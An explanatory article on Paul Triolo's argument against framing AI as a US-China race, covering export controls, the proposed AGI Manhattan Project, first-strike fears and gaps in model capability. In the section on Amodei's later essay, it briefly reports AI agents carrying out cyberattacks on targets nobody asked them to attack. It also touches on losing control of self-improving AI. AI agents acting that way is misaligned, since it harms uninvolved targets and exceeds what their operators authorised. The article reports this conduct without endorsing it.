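# Paul Triolo's critique of the US-China AI arms race framing

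## Who Paul Triolo is and what he argues

Paul Triolo is a technology policy consultant in Washington who specialises in China. Since January 2025 he has argued, in articles and interviews, that the United States is wrong to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a race it has to win against China. He thinks this view rests on a misjudgement of Chinese AI, makes conflict between the two countries more likely, and blocks the cooperation both would need to keep the technology safe. Many officials in Washington and several heads of leading American AI companies hold the view he criticises, and it has shaped US policy since 2022.

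Triolo trained as an electrical engineer and worked for a semiconductor testing firm in Silicon Valley before joining the US government. He spent more than 25 years there, analysing China's rise as a technology power and advising senior policymakers, according to his staff biography, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo*. He was also the lead drafter of several national estimates (formal government assessments) of Chinese science and technology, according to an older profile, SEMI's *Paul Triolo, Eurasia Group*. He then founded the geotechnology practice at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and is now a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads technology policy work. He is an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute and has joined Track 2 dialogues (unofficial talks among experts) with China on chips, export controls and AI, according to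 the 21st Century China Center's *Paul Triolo*. He also writes a newsletter, AIStackDecrypted. He advises companies across the AI supply chain and draws on that work when he argues that policymakers underrate how entangled the US and Chinese economies are. He made this argument in July 2026 in Differentiated Understanding's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, a podcast interview with Grace Shao of the newsletter AI Proem.

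### The race framing

The race framing is the view that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced AI first and that one side's gain is the other's loss. President Trump put it bluntly in July 2026: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*).

The slogan rests on a chain of premises, most of which appear in Transformer's 2026 history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. On this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all mental tasks, is only a few years away. It will arrive abruptly, because AI that can do AI research will improve itself and may soon become superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Whoever has it first will gain a decisive strategic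 advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on every rival. Building it takes huge amounts of compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. American companies design the best of those chips, and a handful of American and allied firms make the machines that produce them. The conclusion is that the United States should build as fast as it can and keep the chips away from China.

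Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the starkest version of the arms race framing in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he says that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival depends on the outcome of the race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies should form a coalition to pursue such an advantage.

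The conclusion holds only if every step in the argument does. If AGI is decades off, there is no finish line to race toward. If it comes gradually, a three-month lead is an advantage of only three months. If good models can be built with fewer or older chips, withholding the best ones does a lot of harm for little benefit.

Triolo disputes some of these links more than others. He more or less accepts that AGI is near. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, his longest treatment of the subject, published in the Cairo Review in mid-2025, he expected "exponential progress towards AGI" into 2026 and 2027. But he doubts that either country will win suddenly. On Differentiated Understanding, he said that no country will wake up one morning with the power to dominate the others. He was also sceptical of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which thinly disguised versions of OpenAI and the Chinese lab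 DeepSeek race to superintelligence. He disputes the premise about chips at length, too.

Triolo's critique fits less well when the race is for market share rather than AGI. Some of Trump's officials do not believe AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea a distraction, and David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", as Transformer reports. By that definition, selling chips to China can count as winning. A contest for market share may be wasteful or bad-tempered, but it never reaches a point where a rival must strike or lose forever, so Triolo's warnings about war apply mainly to people who believe the race has a finish line.

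### Compute governance and choke points

Triolo traces American policy to two ideas that began separately. One is compute governance, which means steering or limiting AI development by controlling who gets advanced chips. It developed among researchers worried about anyone misusing AI. Triolo says early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom indirectly inspired it, and that a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others, drew attention to compute. The other is the "choke point," a technology that so few companies can supply that one country can deny it to another. Its leading champion in government was Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

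Triolo says the two merged in 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about misuse narrowed to a concern about China. He thinks people and money played a large part in this. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that promoted choke points early. Several of the centre's former staff went on to run chip and AI policy under Biden. Transformer, whose main funder is the same foundation under a new name, gives a similar account and names some of the officials.

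But Transformer's history also starts earlier. American alarm about losing to China dates from 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that strict rules on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead, and defence contractors soon used the same argument to seek more military spending on AI. None of these arguments depended on a theory of compute. Triolo's genealogy explains the chip controls well, but it explains the wider appetite for a race less well, because commercial interest had already created much of it.

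He also cites one of the founders, Bostrom, against the policy. In a footnote he quotes Bostrom's judgement that a single company or small group seemed more likely to gain a large advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from cornering the world's computing power. This is a fair point against treating chips as the only thing that matters. It applies only partly to governments, because Bostrom was writing about companies and small groups, and the United States has far more influence over the chip supply than they do.

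In October 2022 the Biden administration greatly widened the export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. It also applied them to foreign companies, which pulled in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. Later rules changed the performance thresholds for chips and put many more Chinese companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, aimed to stop Chinese firms from reaching restricted chips in other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. A month earlier it had banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier limits, but it reversed the ban within months. By July 2026 it had agreed to sales of the H200, which is a couple of generations behind Nvidia's best. Chinese companies could also still rent restricted chips remotely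 in countries such as Japan.

Triolo granted on Differentiated Understanding that the controls had plainly slowed China's production of advanced chips, but he questions whether the benefits of the delay justify the harm. He put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at perhaps two or three months, and asked whether a gap of that size matters. He weighed it against the losses of American toolmakers, who had to pull their staff out of Chinese chip factories and now face Chinese competitors abroad. He also pointed to Beijing's retaliation, above all its licensing of rare earths, which are used in the magnets and chamber linings of chipmaking machines.

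In the Cairo Review essay, he estimates the cost to the industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. No one can observe how good Chinese models would be today if the controls had never existed. He is making an informed judgement when he weighs the controls' harms against their benefits, and someone who thinks even a few months' lead could be decisive will weigh them differently.

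### The three claims

Triolo argues that uncertainty could lead to conflict, because neither government will know exactly how close the other is to AGI. If both believe that the first to reach it will dominate, each has a reason to act early, with a cyberattack or even a physical strike on the data centres that train the most advanced models. Taiwan adds to the danger because TSMC, a manufacturer there, makes the most advanced AI chips. Triolo writes that if the Chinese government thought American labs were nearing AGI on those chips, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't. The argument holds even if reaching AGI first would not bring a decisive strategic advantage, so long as both governments take that possibility seriously.

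It is also speculative. Triolo offers no evidence that Chinese planners reason like this, and in 2025 he thought officials in Beijing had probably not worked through what the American framing implied. A defender of the race could also reply that if AGI would bring that much power, Beijing would have a motive to act whatever language Washington used.

Triolo proposed a slower mechanism in June 2026, in the Cairo Review article *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* American labs warn that their models could enable catastrophic cyber or biological attacks. More convincing warnings strengthen the case for denying China the technology and give Beijing more reason to see those labs as part of a US national security project. Both governments then bring their labs closer to the state. Triolo calls the likely result "mutual insecurity". This version seems easier to defend because it requires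 only that each government see the other's precautions as hostile, not that superintelligence be imminent or that anyone plan a first strike.

Triolo argues that Washington misreads both China's intentions and its capabilities. He describes all the companies building China's most advanced models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military, and says their work goes into products for consumers and businesses. He complains that American policy dwells on a hypothetical weapon and ignores what AI could do for Chinese health care or green technology. He also thinks the officials who designed the export controls overestimated how far a shortage of chips would hold Chinese labs back, and he usually cites DeepSeek as his example. Because his claim about military links covers all of these companies, one clear counterexample would damage it.

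Triolo's argument about safety starts from the fact that China has several of the world's leading labs, so safety rules that exclude it cannot work globally. In a race, he argues, each side treats the other's proposals as manoeuvres. Washington considers banning Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them), Beijing considers holding them back, and distrust grows. Meanwhile, criminals and extremists get access to more powerful systems. Graylin and Triolo (2025) made that last threat central to *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, calling it the real existential danger and urging the two governments to face it together. The difficulty with this argument is that disputes over trade, spying and Taiwan might block cooperation on AI even if nobody in Washington ever spoke of a race.

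The claims do not stand or fall together. Washington could be entirely right about Chinese ambitions and the race could still be dangerous.

### How the argument developed

Triolo first made the case with Alvin Wang Graylin, then a global vice president at the technology company HTC. In January 2025 both spoke to WIRED magazine, and MIT Technology Review published their joint article on 21 January. In it, they cited a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, as an example of "winner takes all" thinking that could bring about the conflict its proponents feared.

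Graylin has since made his own arguments, some of them blunter, which should not be attributed to Triolo. In Lindsay's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he dismissed as "complete BS" the idea that America must go as fast as it can because China will never slow down. But in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he also accepts that the competition is real and that Washington has genuine strategic concerns.

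Triolo first discussed his views at length without a co-author in *The Truth About DeepSeek* (Wright, 2025), a podcast recorded on 5 February 2025. DeepSeek had just startled the American technology industry, and he and the journalist Robert Wright discussed the company's ties to the Chinese government, Triolo's objections to the idea of an AGI "takeoff", and whether the chip controls had backfired. His Cairo Review essay, published a few months later, traced the history of compute governance, argued against the idea of decisive strategic advantage, and set out a scenario about Taiwan, all of which the joint article had lacked.

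That summer he reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai on the Sinica podcast, where the host, Kuo (2025), noted that China's premier had just proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Triolo returned a year later for the next conference. By then Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from general release, and the White House had temporarily restricted Fable 5, the public version. He told Differentiated Understanding that the episode had exposed how unprepared both governments were, and he called the planned talks between them something like humanity's last chance to get the problem under control.

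That is a marked change of tone. In January 2025 he and Graylin had complained that AI safety experts were scaring the public, and had written that no credible research showed more capable AI becoming "increasingly evil". By July 2026 Triolo was worried about AI that improves itself and about people losing control of it. He and Graylin had also written in their joint article that the gap between leading American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared", but by July 2026 he thought a small gap remained. His new worry strengthens his case for cooperation, but it also moves him closer to the people he criticises, many of whom want to hold China back because they think AI could become that dangerous.

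He made the argument most recently in a second Sinica Podcast conversation, *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), recorded in Beijing just after the 2026 conference. Xi Jinping had attended in person for the first time, and the cooperation organisation now existed, with 29 founding members. Triolo and Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, discussed how treating AI as a security matter deprives safety advocates in both countries of resources. They also discussed what to expect from the AI talks that Trump and Xi had agreed to start, which were then planned for September.

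## The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the USCC asked Congress to launch a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The proposal closely fits Triolo's warnings about a race, since the Commission itself used the word "racing" and wanted public funding for the programme.

### What the Commission asked for

The proposal comes first in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). It would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, though the Commission named no sum. It would also have the secretary of defense assign items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority level for national defence orders. Companies must fill DX-rated orders before those of other customers,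 so a data centre for the project could have received chips or electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project. He was not proposing that the government take over the labs.

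The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different targets, and the second is closer to superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out on the day of publication, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, and asked what it would mean to achieve the goal.

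The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) records that all 12 commissioners voted for it, and it lists the AGI programme among its ten most important recommendations. None of its 32 recommendations deals with the safety of advanced AI. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks but answered mainly that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. That doesn't address the danger, because if nobody can control a system, it makes little difference who owns it.

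### The evidence that China was racing

The Commission set out its evidence in a chapter called *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a 2024 initiative, "AI+", to spread digital technology through the economy. It gave an estimate of more than $150 billion for state-led investment in chips since 2014, and described Chinese work on military uses such as autonomous vehicles and decision-making. But it also judged that the United States was ahead in chips, compute and models, and that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. To show that Chinese companies were short of hardware, it quoted Triolo and the analyst Kendra Schaefer, who had written that most of these companies could not amass advanced chips on the American scale.

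All this is evidence that China wants a large, self-sufficient AI industry, but much weaker evidence that it was trying to build AGI first. Lovely found that AGI came up only in the passages recommending that America race to it. He read the 2017 plan's target, an AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, as ordinary industrial ambition. He also found basic mistakes, including references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. He compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

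Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that the countries quickest to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That argument is a reason to want to be first, but it is not evidence of what China is doing.

Kuiken had a better argument. He told Axios that the United States should assume China's progress will surprise it, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China is further ahead than anyone thought. DeepSeek's success two months after the Commission's report made this look sensible. On this view, the programme is insurance against a Chinese lead, so it does not require proof that one exists. But Beijing, which had just watched an official American body call for a race, could use the same reasoning. The reasoning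 also has no natural limit, because a lack of evidence about China can never count against it.

Lovely was careful not to claim that China had no such project, and the Commission received classified briefings that it could not publish. But Kuiken defended the idea by saying that America should not wait for proof, which suggests that he was not relying on secret proof.

### What became of the idea

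In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials, while Congress was busy with the budget. The phrase "Manhattan Project" became more popular than the proposed programme. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, called for a similar effort in a speech, Foreign Policy reported. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by Arden Berg and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, notes that the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in the first half of 2025. It estimates that a national project could bring forward the growth of computing power for AI by about two years.

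The Trump administration took up the race but did not adopt the Commission's plan for it. Its AI strategy of July 2025 made "dominance in this global race" the main goal. According to Lawfare, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, later told the military that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The closest the administration came to a national project was the Genesis Mission of late 2025, which applies AI to scientific research using the Energy Department's laboratories. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, argued in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025) that the mission was not a Manhattan Project and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit AI.

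In June 2026, Triolo surveyed American policy and described reporting rules, defence contracts and voluntary testing of new models, but no federal programme to build AGI. The leading labs were still private companies.

### A CERN for AI

In January 2025, Triolo said in WIRED's *Why 'Beating China' in AI Brings Its Own Risks* that a worldwide effort like a "CERN for AI" would bring far more value than the Manhattan Project for AI that "many on the Hill" were promoting. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries built together after the war, and scientists from all over the world use it. Triolo was referring to proposals in Congress generally. He and Graylin criticised the USCC's report by name in their joint article that month, but he did not mention the Commission to WIRED or in either of his Cairo Review essays.

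A shared laboratory would have one clear advantage on Triolo's own theory of the danger, because the governments working in it would know roughly how far the work had got. But he left open the details, which are the difficult part. Particle physicists can publish what they find at CERN without giving any member an obvious military edge, whereas members of a laboratory that built advanced AI could each take the technology home and use it against the others. Companies would also have to hand over their most valuable secrets or compete with the laboratory.

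His later proposals are more modest. In the 2025 essay he asked for talks between the two governments, more openness from the labs, and the inclusion of Chinese companies in industry safety groups. By July 2026 he was describing a neutral international body to set standards, loosely modelled on the agency that monitors nuclear technology. This body would inspect AI that others build, which seems much easier to agree on than building AI together.

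He also wanted the whole industry to publish its model weights eventually, so that nobody would have to guess what a rival could do. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful systems, since publishing the weights might reassure the US and Chinese governments about each other while giving everyone else access to those systems.

### From uncertainty to attack

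In The Cairo Review, Triolo gives his fullest account of how a race could end in an attack. In his scenario, as models improve, American companies stop releasing their best work and move closer to their government, so even US allies can no longer judge how near anyone is to AGI. Each government may then decide that the race has come down to one or two companies and steer scarce chips to them. That makes those companies targets for the early attack Triolo fears.

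Such an attack could easily rest on a mistake, with China striking an American project that was still years from success.

A Manhattan Project would push events along this path. It would make the goal public, concentrate the compute and give the work a military priority rating, and Beijing would have to plan for the possibility that it succeeds.

Triolo's fear that Beijing might move against Taiwan is the weakest part of the argument. An attack on TSMC would stop the supply of new chips but leave the ones already in American data centres running. Triolo wrote in mid-2025 that both countries had enough compute for at least the next two generations of models. If AGI were close, seizing or blockading Taiwan would be a slow way to prevent it and would do China enormous harm, so sabotage would make more sense. The argument is stronger if AGI is further off and Beijing expects American companies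 to need several more generations of Taiwanese chips.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the argument more formally in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing, they say, assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If both assumptions are true, they argue, the country that is behind has a strong reason to stop its rival by force, so the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. They add that a race makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that whoever did control it could threaten democracy at home.

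Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and it races only because it expects the other to. If they are right, reliable ways of checking on each other could be enough to stop the race. If the prisoner's dilemma is the better description, checking alone would not be enough, because each side would still want to cheat.

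They grant the decisive advantage and show that it undermines the case for racing, whereas Triolo doubts the advantage and worries about governments that believe in it. The danger he describes depends on governments being mistaken, but under their argument two well-informed governments could still end up at war.

Some people who want America to compete hard have reached a similar view. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority "rather than move to prevent it", as Fortune (2025) reported. They propose that each country keep the ability to sabotage a rival's sudden bid for superintelligence, so that countries deter such bids much as nuclear powers deter one another. Triolo, by contrast, treats the threat of such attacks as the main danger.

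### The case for an American lead

The two best-known arguments for a lead are in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Dario Amodei, both published in 2024. Triolo had not yet made his case in public, so they respond to the argument rather than to him.

Aschenbrenner thinks the most dangerous race is a close one. If two countries are a month or two apart, neither can risk stopping to fix a safety problem. A country that is a year or two ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe. He expects China to accept a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would limit its own superintelligence work in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America will leave it alone.

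Amodei's plan was similar. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up. Triolo replied that anyone who expected this to work was in for a "rude awakening" about how great powers behave. He also pointed out that Amodei had warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

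Aschenbrenner is right that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to work on safety. But Triolo argues that the same lead frightens China, and the plan works only if China does nothing while its position gets worse. A lead therefore lowers the risk of an accident in a rushed American laboratory but raises the risk of an attack on it. Which risk is greater depends on Beijing's reaction, and nobody knows what that would be.

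In a reply that Obsolete published with Lovely's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do with its lead in the year before China caught up. It could attack Chinese AI programmes, or it could enjoy a year of rapid growth and then face a rival with AGI anyway. Amodei's answer is that it would bargain from strength. But the bargain works only if China believes that America might otherwise use its advantage, and that belief could provoke China to attack early.

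Amodei's view has since shifted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Under his plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where this was possible and they could verify compliance.

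This brings Amodei closer to Triolo on the danger and gives China a part in the solution, but Amodei still wants to preserve the American lead. Triolo had already objected to that combination in June 2026, when he wrote in The Cairo Review that Anthropic was merging the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the separate claim that America should stay decisively ahead of China. Chinese officials could easily see an agreement among democracies as a way to coordinate to keep that lead, whatever the democracies intended.

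Critics on both sides of the debate objected to Amodei's plan. Elliot Leavy dismissed it in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). Stefan Bauschard, in *The Race to What?* (2026), agreed that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Defenders of the race need to answer this question, because the case for taking such large risks depends on the answer.

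### Gradual progress and sudden fear

Triolo expects AI to improve gradually. He wrote in June 2026 that self-improving AI might be less than a year away, but that even it would not arrive in a single moment like the first atomic test. If he is right, a decisive advantage is less likely, but so is the attack he warns about, because there would be no obvious last chance to strike.

Triolo can reply that fear of a decisive advantage is enough to create the danger. That reply is sound but limited, and it explains why he spends so much effort on how Americans talk about AI. If officials in Washington and Beijing came to share his view of progress, much of the danger would disappear. It also means that his warning is strongest where he has failed to persuade people of his forecast.

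Gradual progress does not rule out a decisive advantage, however. If better AI speeds up research, a country that is three months ahead will improve faster than its rival, and its lead can grow to six months and then a year without a sudden jump. Triolo could be right that nobody will wake up one morning with the power to dominate, and a country could still acquire that power over several years. To rule this out, he would need to show that the country behind can keep catching up, by copying or by finding cheaper methods.

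### Nationalising the labs

Triolo opposes a state-led race, yet in July 2026 he told Differentiated Understanding that "some level of nationalization is gonna have to happen". He found it hard to imagine governments leaving such a powerful technology entirely to private companies, particularly if people might lose control of it.

His article in the Cairo Review a month earlier was more of a forecast. He thought neither country was close to seizing its labs, but that "soft nationalization" had already begun in the United States. He expected the government to first demand information about new models, then gain a say over who may use them, and later draw the labs into classified work, with priority access to chips and power. It would seize the labs outright only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. He wrote that China has less need to seize anything because it can already direct its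 companies through licences, procurement and the allocation of compute, and that a heavy-handed takeover might drive away the researchers it depends on.

The evidence from the United States was recent. The Pentagon had clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for giving the government access to new models 30 days before release. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

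Triolo can consistently want the state to decide when a model is safe to release and oppose a state race to build one. But the two are hard to tell apart from abroad. He warns that each country is likely to mistake the other's safety oversight for preparation for war, and a government that followed his advice on oversight would run that risk too. He therefore thinks oversight has to come with some agreement between the two countries. Without one, the later stages he describes, in which labs depend on defence contracts and get chips and power ahead of other customers, would give the United States much of what the Commission asked for in 2024, even if Congress never voted for it.

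## DeepSeek and the aims of Chinese AI labs

Triolo disputes two assumptions behind the case for protecting an American lead, that the lead exists and that China is trying to overtake it. He thinks Chinese models are too close behind for the gap to matter much, and he doubts that China is trying to build AGI.

### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the day before Triolo and Graylin published a joint article claiming that the gap had "essentially disappeared". R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and came within five points of o1 in programming and graduate-level science.

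R1 was still slightly behind o1 on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and R1 139.3. The best American score was rising by about 14 points a year, so R1 was roughly where American models had been four months earlier. OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, but had not yet released it.

The gap did not keep shrinking, either. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found that it was the best Chinese model the center had tested, but about eight months behind (CAISI 2026).

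People disagree so much about the gap because its size in that evaluation depended on the test. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the private result is probably the better guide. The Council on Foreign Relations, which thought the gap might be widening, reported that DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months.

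Yet Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. The two findings are compatible, because leading models have similar scores on public rankings and a difference of a few per cent can take months to make up.

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, judged it comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but behind each company's newest model. Kimi K3's results varied greatly by task. The coding and mathematics scores below come from The Decoder, the office-work scores from Artificial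 Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), and the cyber results from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, ranked by human preference | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work with large sets of files, rating | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Epoch's hardest mathematics problems | about 39% | close to 90% |
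| Average progress through a 32-step simulated cyberattack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and suspected that it did better on tests than in practice. The table fits his view better. Kimi K3 came closest on tasks where people judge how good the output looks, and was furthest behind on hard mathematics and hacking, where success can be checked objectively.

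The evidence since then is mixed. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May, and a newer DeepSeek model came second in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity ranking, as Park (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. A month later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months.

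Triolo's July 2026 figure of two or three months is therefore at the optimistic end. One of his examples was GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu that he said matched Anthropic's Fable on some tests. It got only as far as step 11 in the simulated cyberattack.

All these comparisons cover publicly available models, and Anthropic had already shown with Mythos that an American company may hold back its best model. Triolo says Chinese labs are under heavy commercial pressure to keep releasing models, so they probably hold back less. If so, the real American lead is somewhat larger than the lead among public models.

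### Whether compute still decides

In May 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said DeepSeek was over-hyped and no threat, but that with unlimited compute it "might become a closer competitor", as Triolo recorded in The Cairo Review. This was a common reply to the excitement about DeepSeek.

Amodei had made the argument at length that January in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, to be close to American models seven to ten months older. Its low training cost did not surprise him, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, and V3 was roughly on the trend he expected. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on a better model instead of buying fewer chips, so efficiency makes each chip more valuable. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at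 almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought export controls would determine whether China could have it too.

American labs used far more compute than Chinese labs in 2025. Epoch's rough estimates imply that OpenAI used about 16 times as much to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, and that Elon Musk's xAI used about 120 times as much as Moonshot to train Grok 4. Yet Kimi scored only five points below GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and less than three below Grok 4.

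This supports Triolo's view that Chinese labs get a lot out of their chips. So does a closer comparison of two open-weight models that Alibaba and OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. The models were trained with about the same amount of computation, and Alibaba's scored almost six points higher, although the margins of error overlap.

But some of the saving may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", and Ahmed lists an American crackdown on the practice among the reasons Chinese labs may fall back. Distillation lets a lab follow a rival without repeating all of its expensive work, but it is much less useful for overtaking that rival. A Chinese lab's low compute use therefore doesn't show that it could reach AGI first with so few chips.

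### Whether the controls made Chinese labs efficient

Triolo argues that export controls caused much of this efficiency. He says DeepSeek's engineers could not buy all the chips they wanted, so they learned to program the hardware directly, without relying on CUDA, the software layer most developers use with Nvidia's chips.

The chip shortage surely gave Chinese labs a reason to economise, but it is harder to show that it left them better off. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. American labs have also cut their costs, without facing such a ban.

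The argument is much stronger for hardware. In 2025, companies running AI services in China told Triolo privately that they were under orders to use Huawei's chips and found them hard to work with. By July 2026, DeepSeek was helping Huawei improve its software, and Triolo told Differentiated Understanding that the gap with Nvidia was closing. Developers who could freely buy Nvidia chips would have had little reason to do that work.

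Advanced chips are still scarce. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and is pushing older ones to their limits. According to Triolo, more than 90% of the phone chips it makes on these older machines work, but the share is much lower for larger and denser AI chips. He expected SMIC to add capacity within six months, perhaps doubling its output of advanced chips, though Huawei, several start-ups and the big internet companies were competing for that capacity.

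The controls have made compute scarce now but are helping to create a Chinese industry that could end the scarcity later. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives. Triolo points out that some supporters of the controls expect them to take a decade to produce a clear advantage, and AGI may well be here by then. But his short timeline also counts against him, because Huawei's plan for its AI chips runs to about 2030, and if AGI comes in the next year or two, most of those chips will arrive too late to matter. He conceded in 2025 that the controls would complicate Chinese access to large amounts of compute until domestic supply grew.

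### Cheap and good enough

By July 2026 Triolo relied less on the claim that Chinese models had caught up. He argued instead that a model near the frontier is good enough for most uses, so it matters less who has the best one. He cited reports that American companies including Microsoft and Coinbase were using or considering Chinese open-weight models. A company can run such a model on its own machines, where neither the developer nor the US government can cut off access.

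Usage figures support him. China Daily reported that over the 30 days to early October, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, and a Zhipu model was third. The figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are better evidence about developers who shop around than about the whole market.

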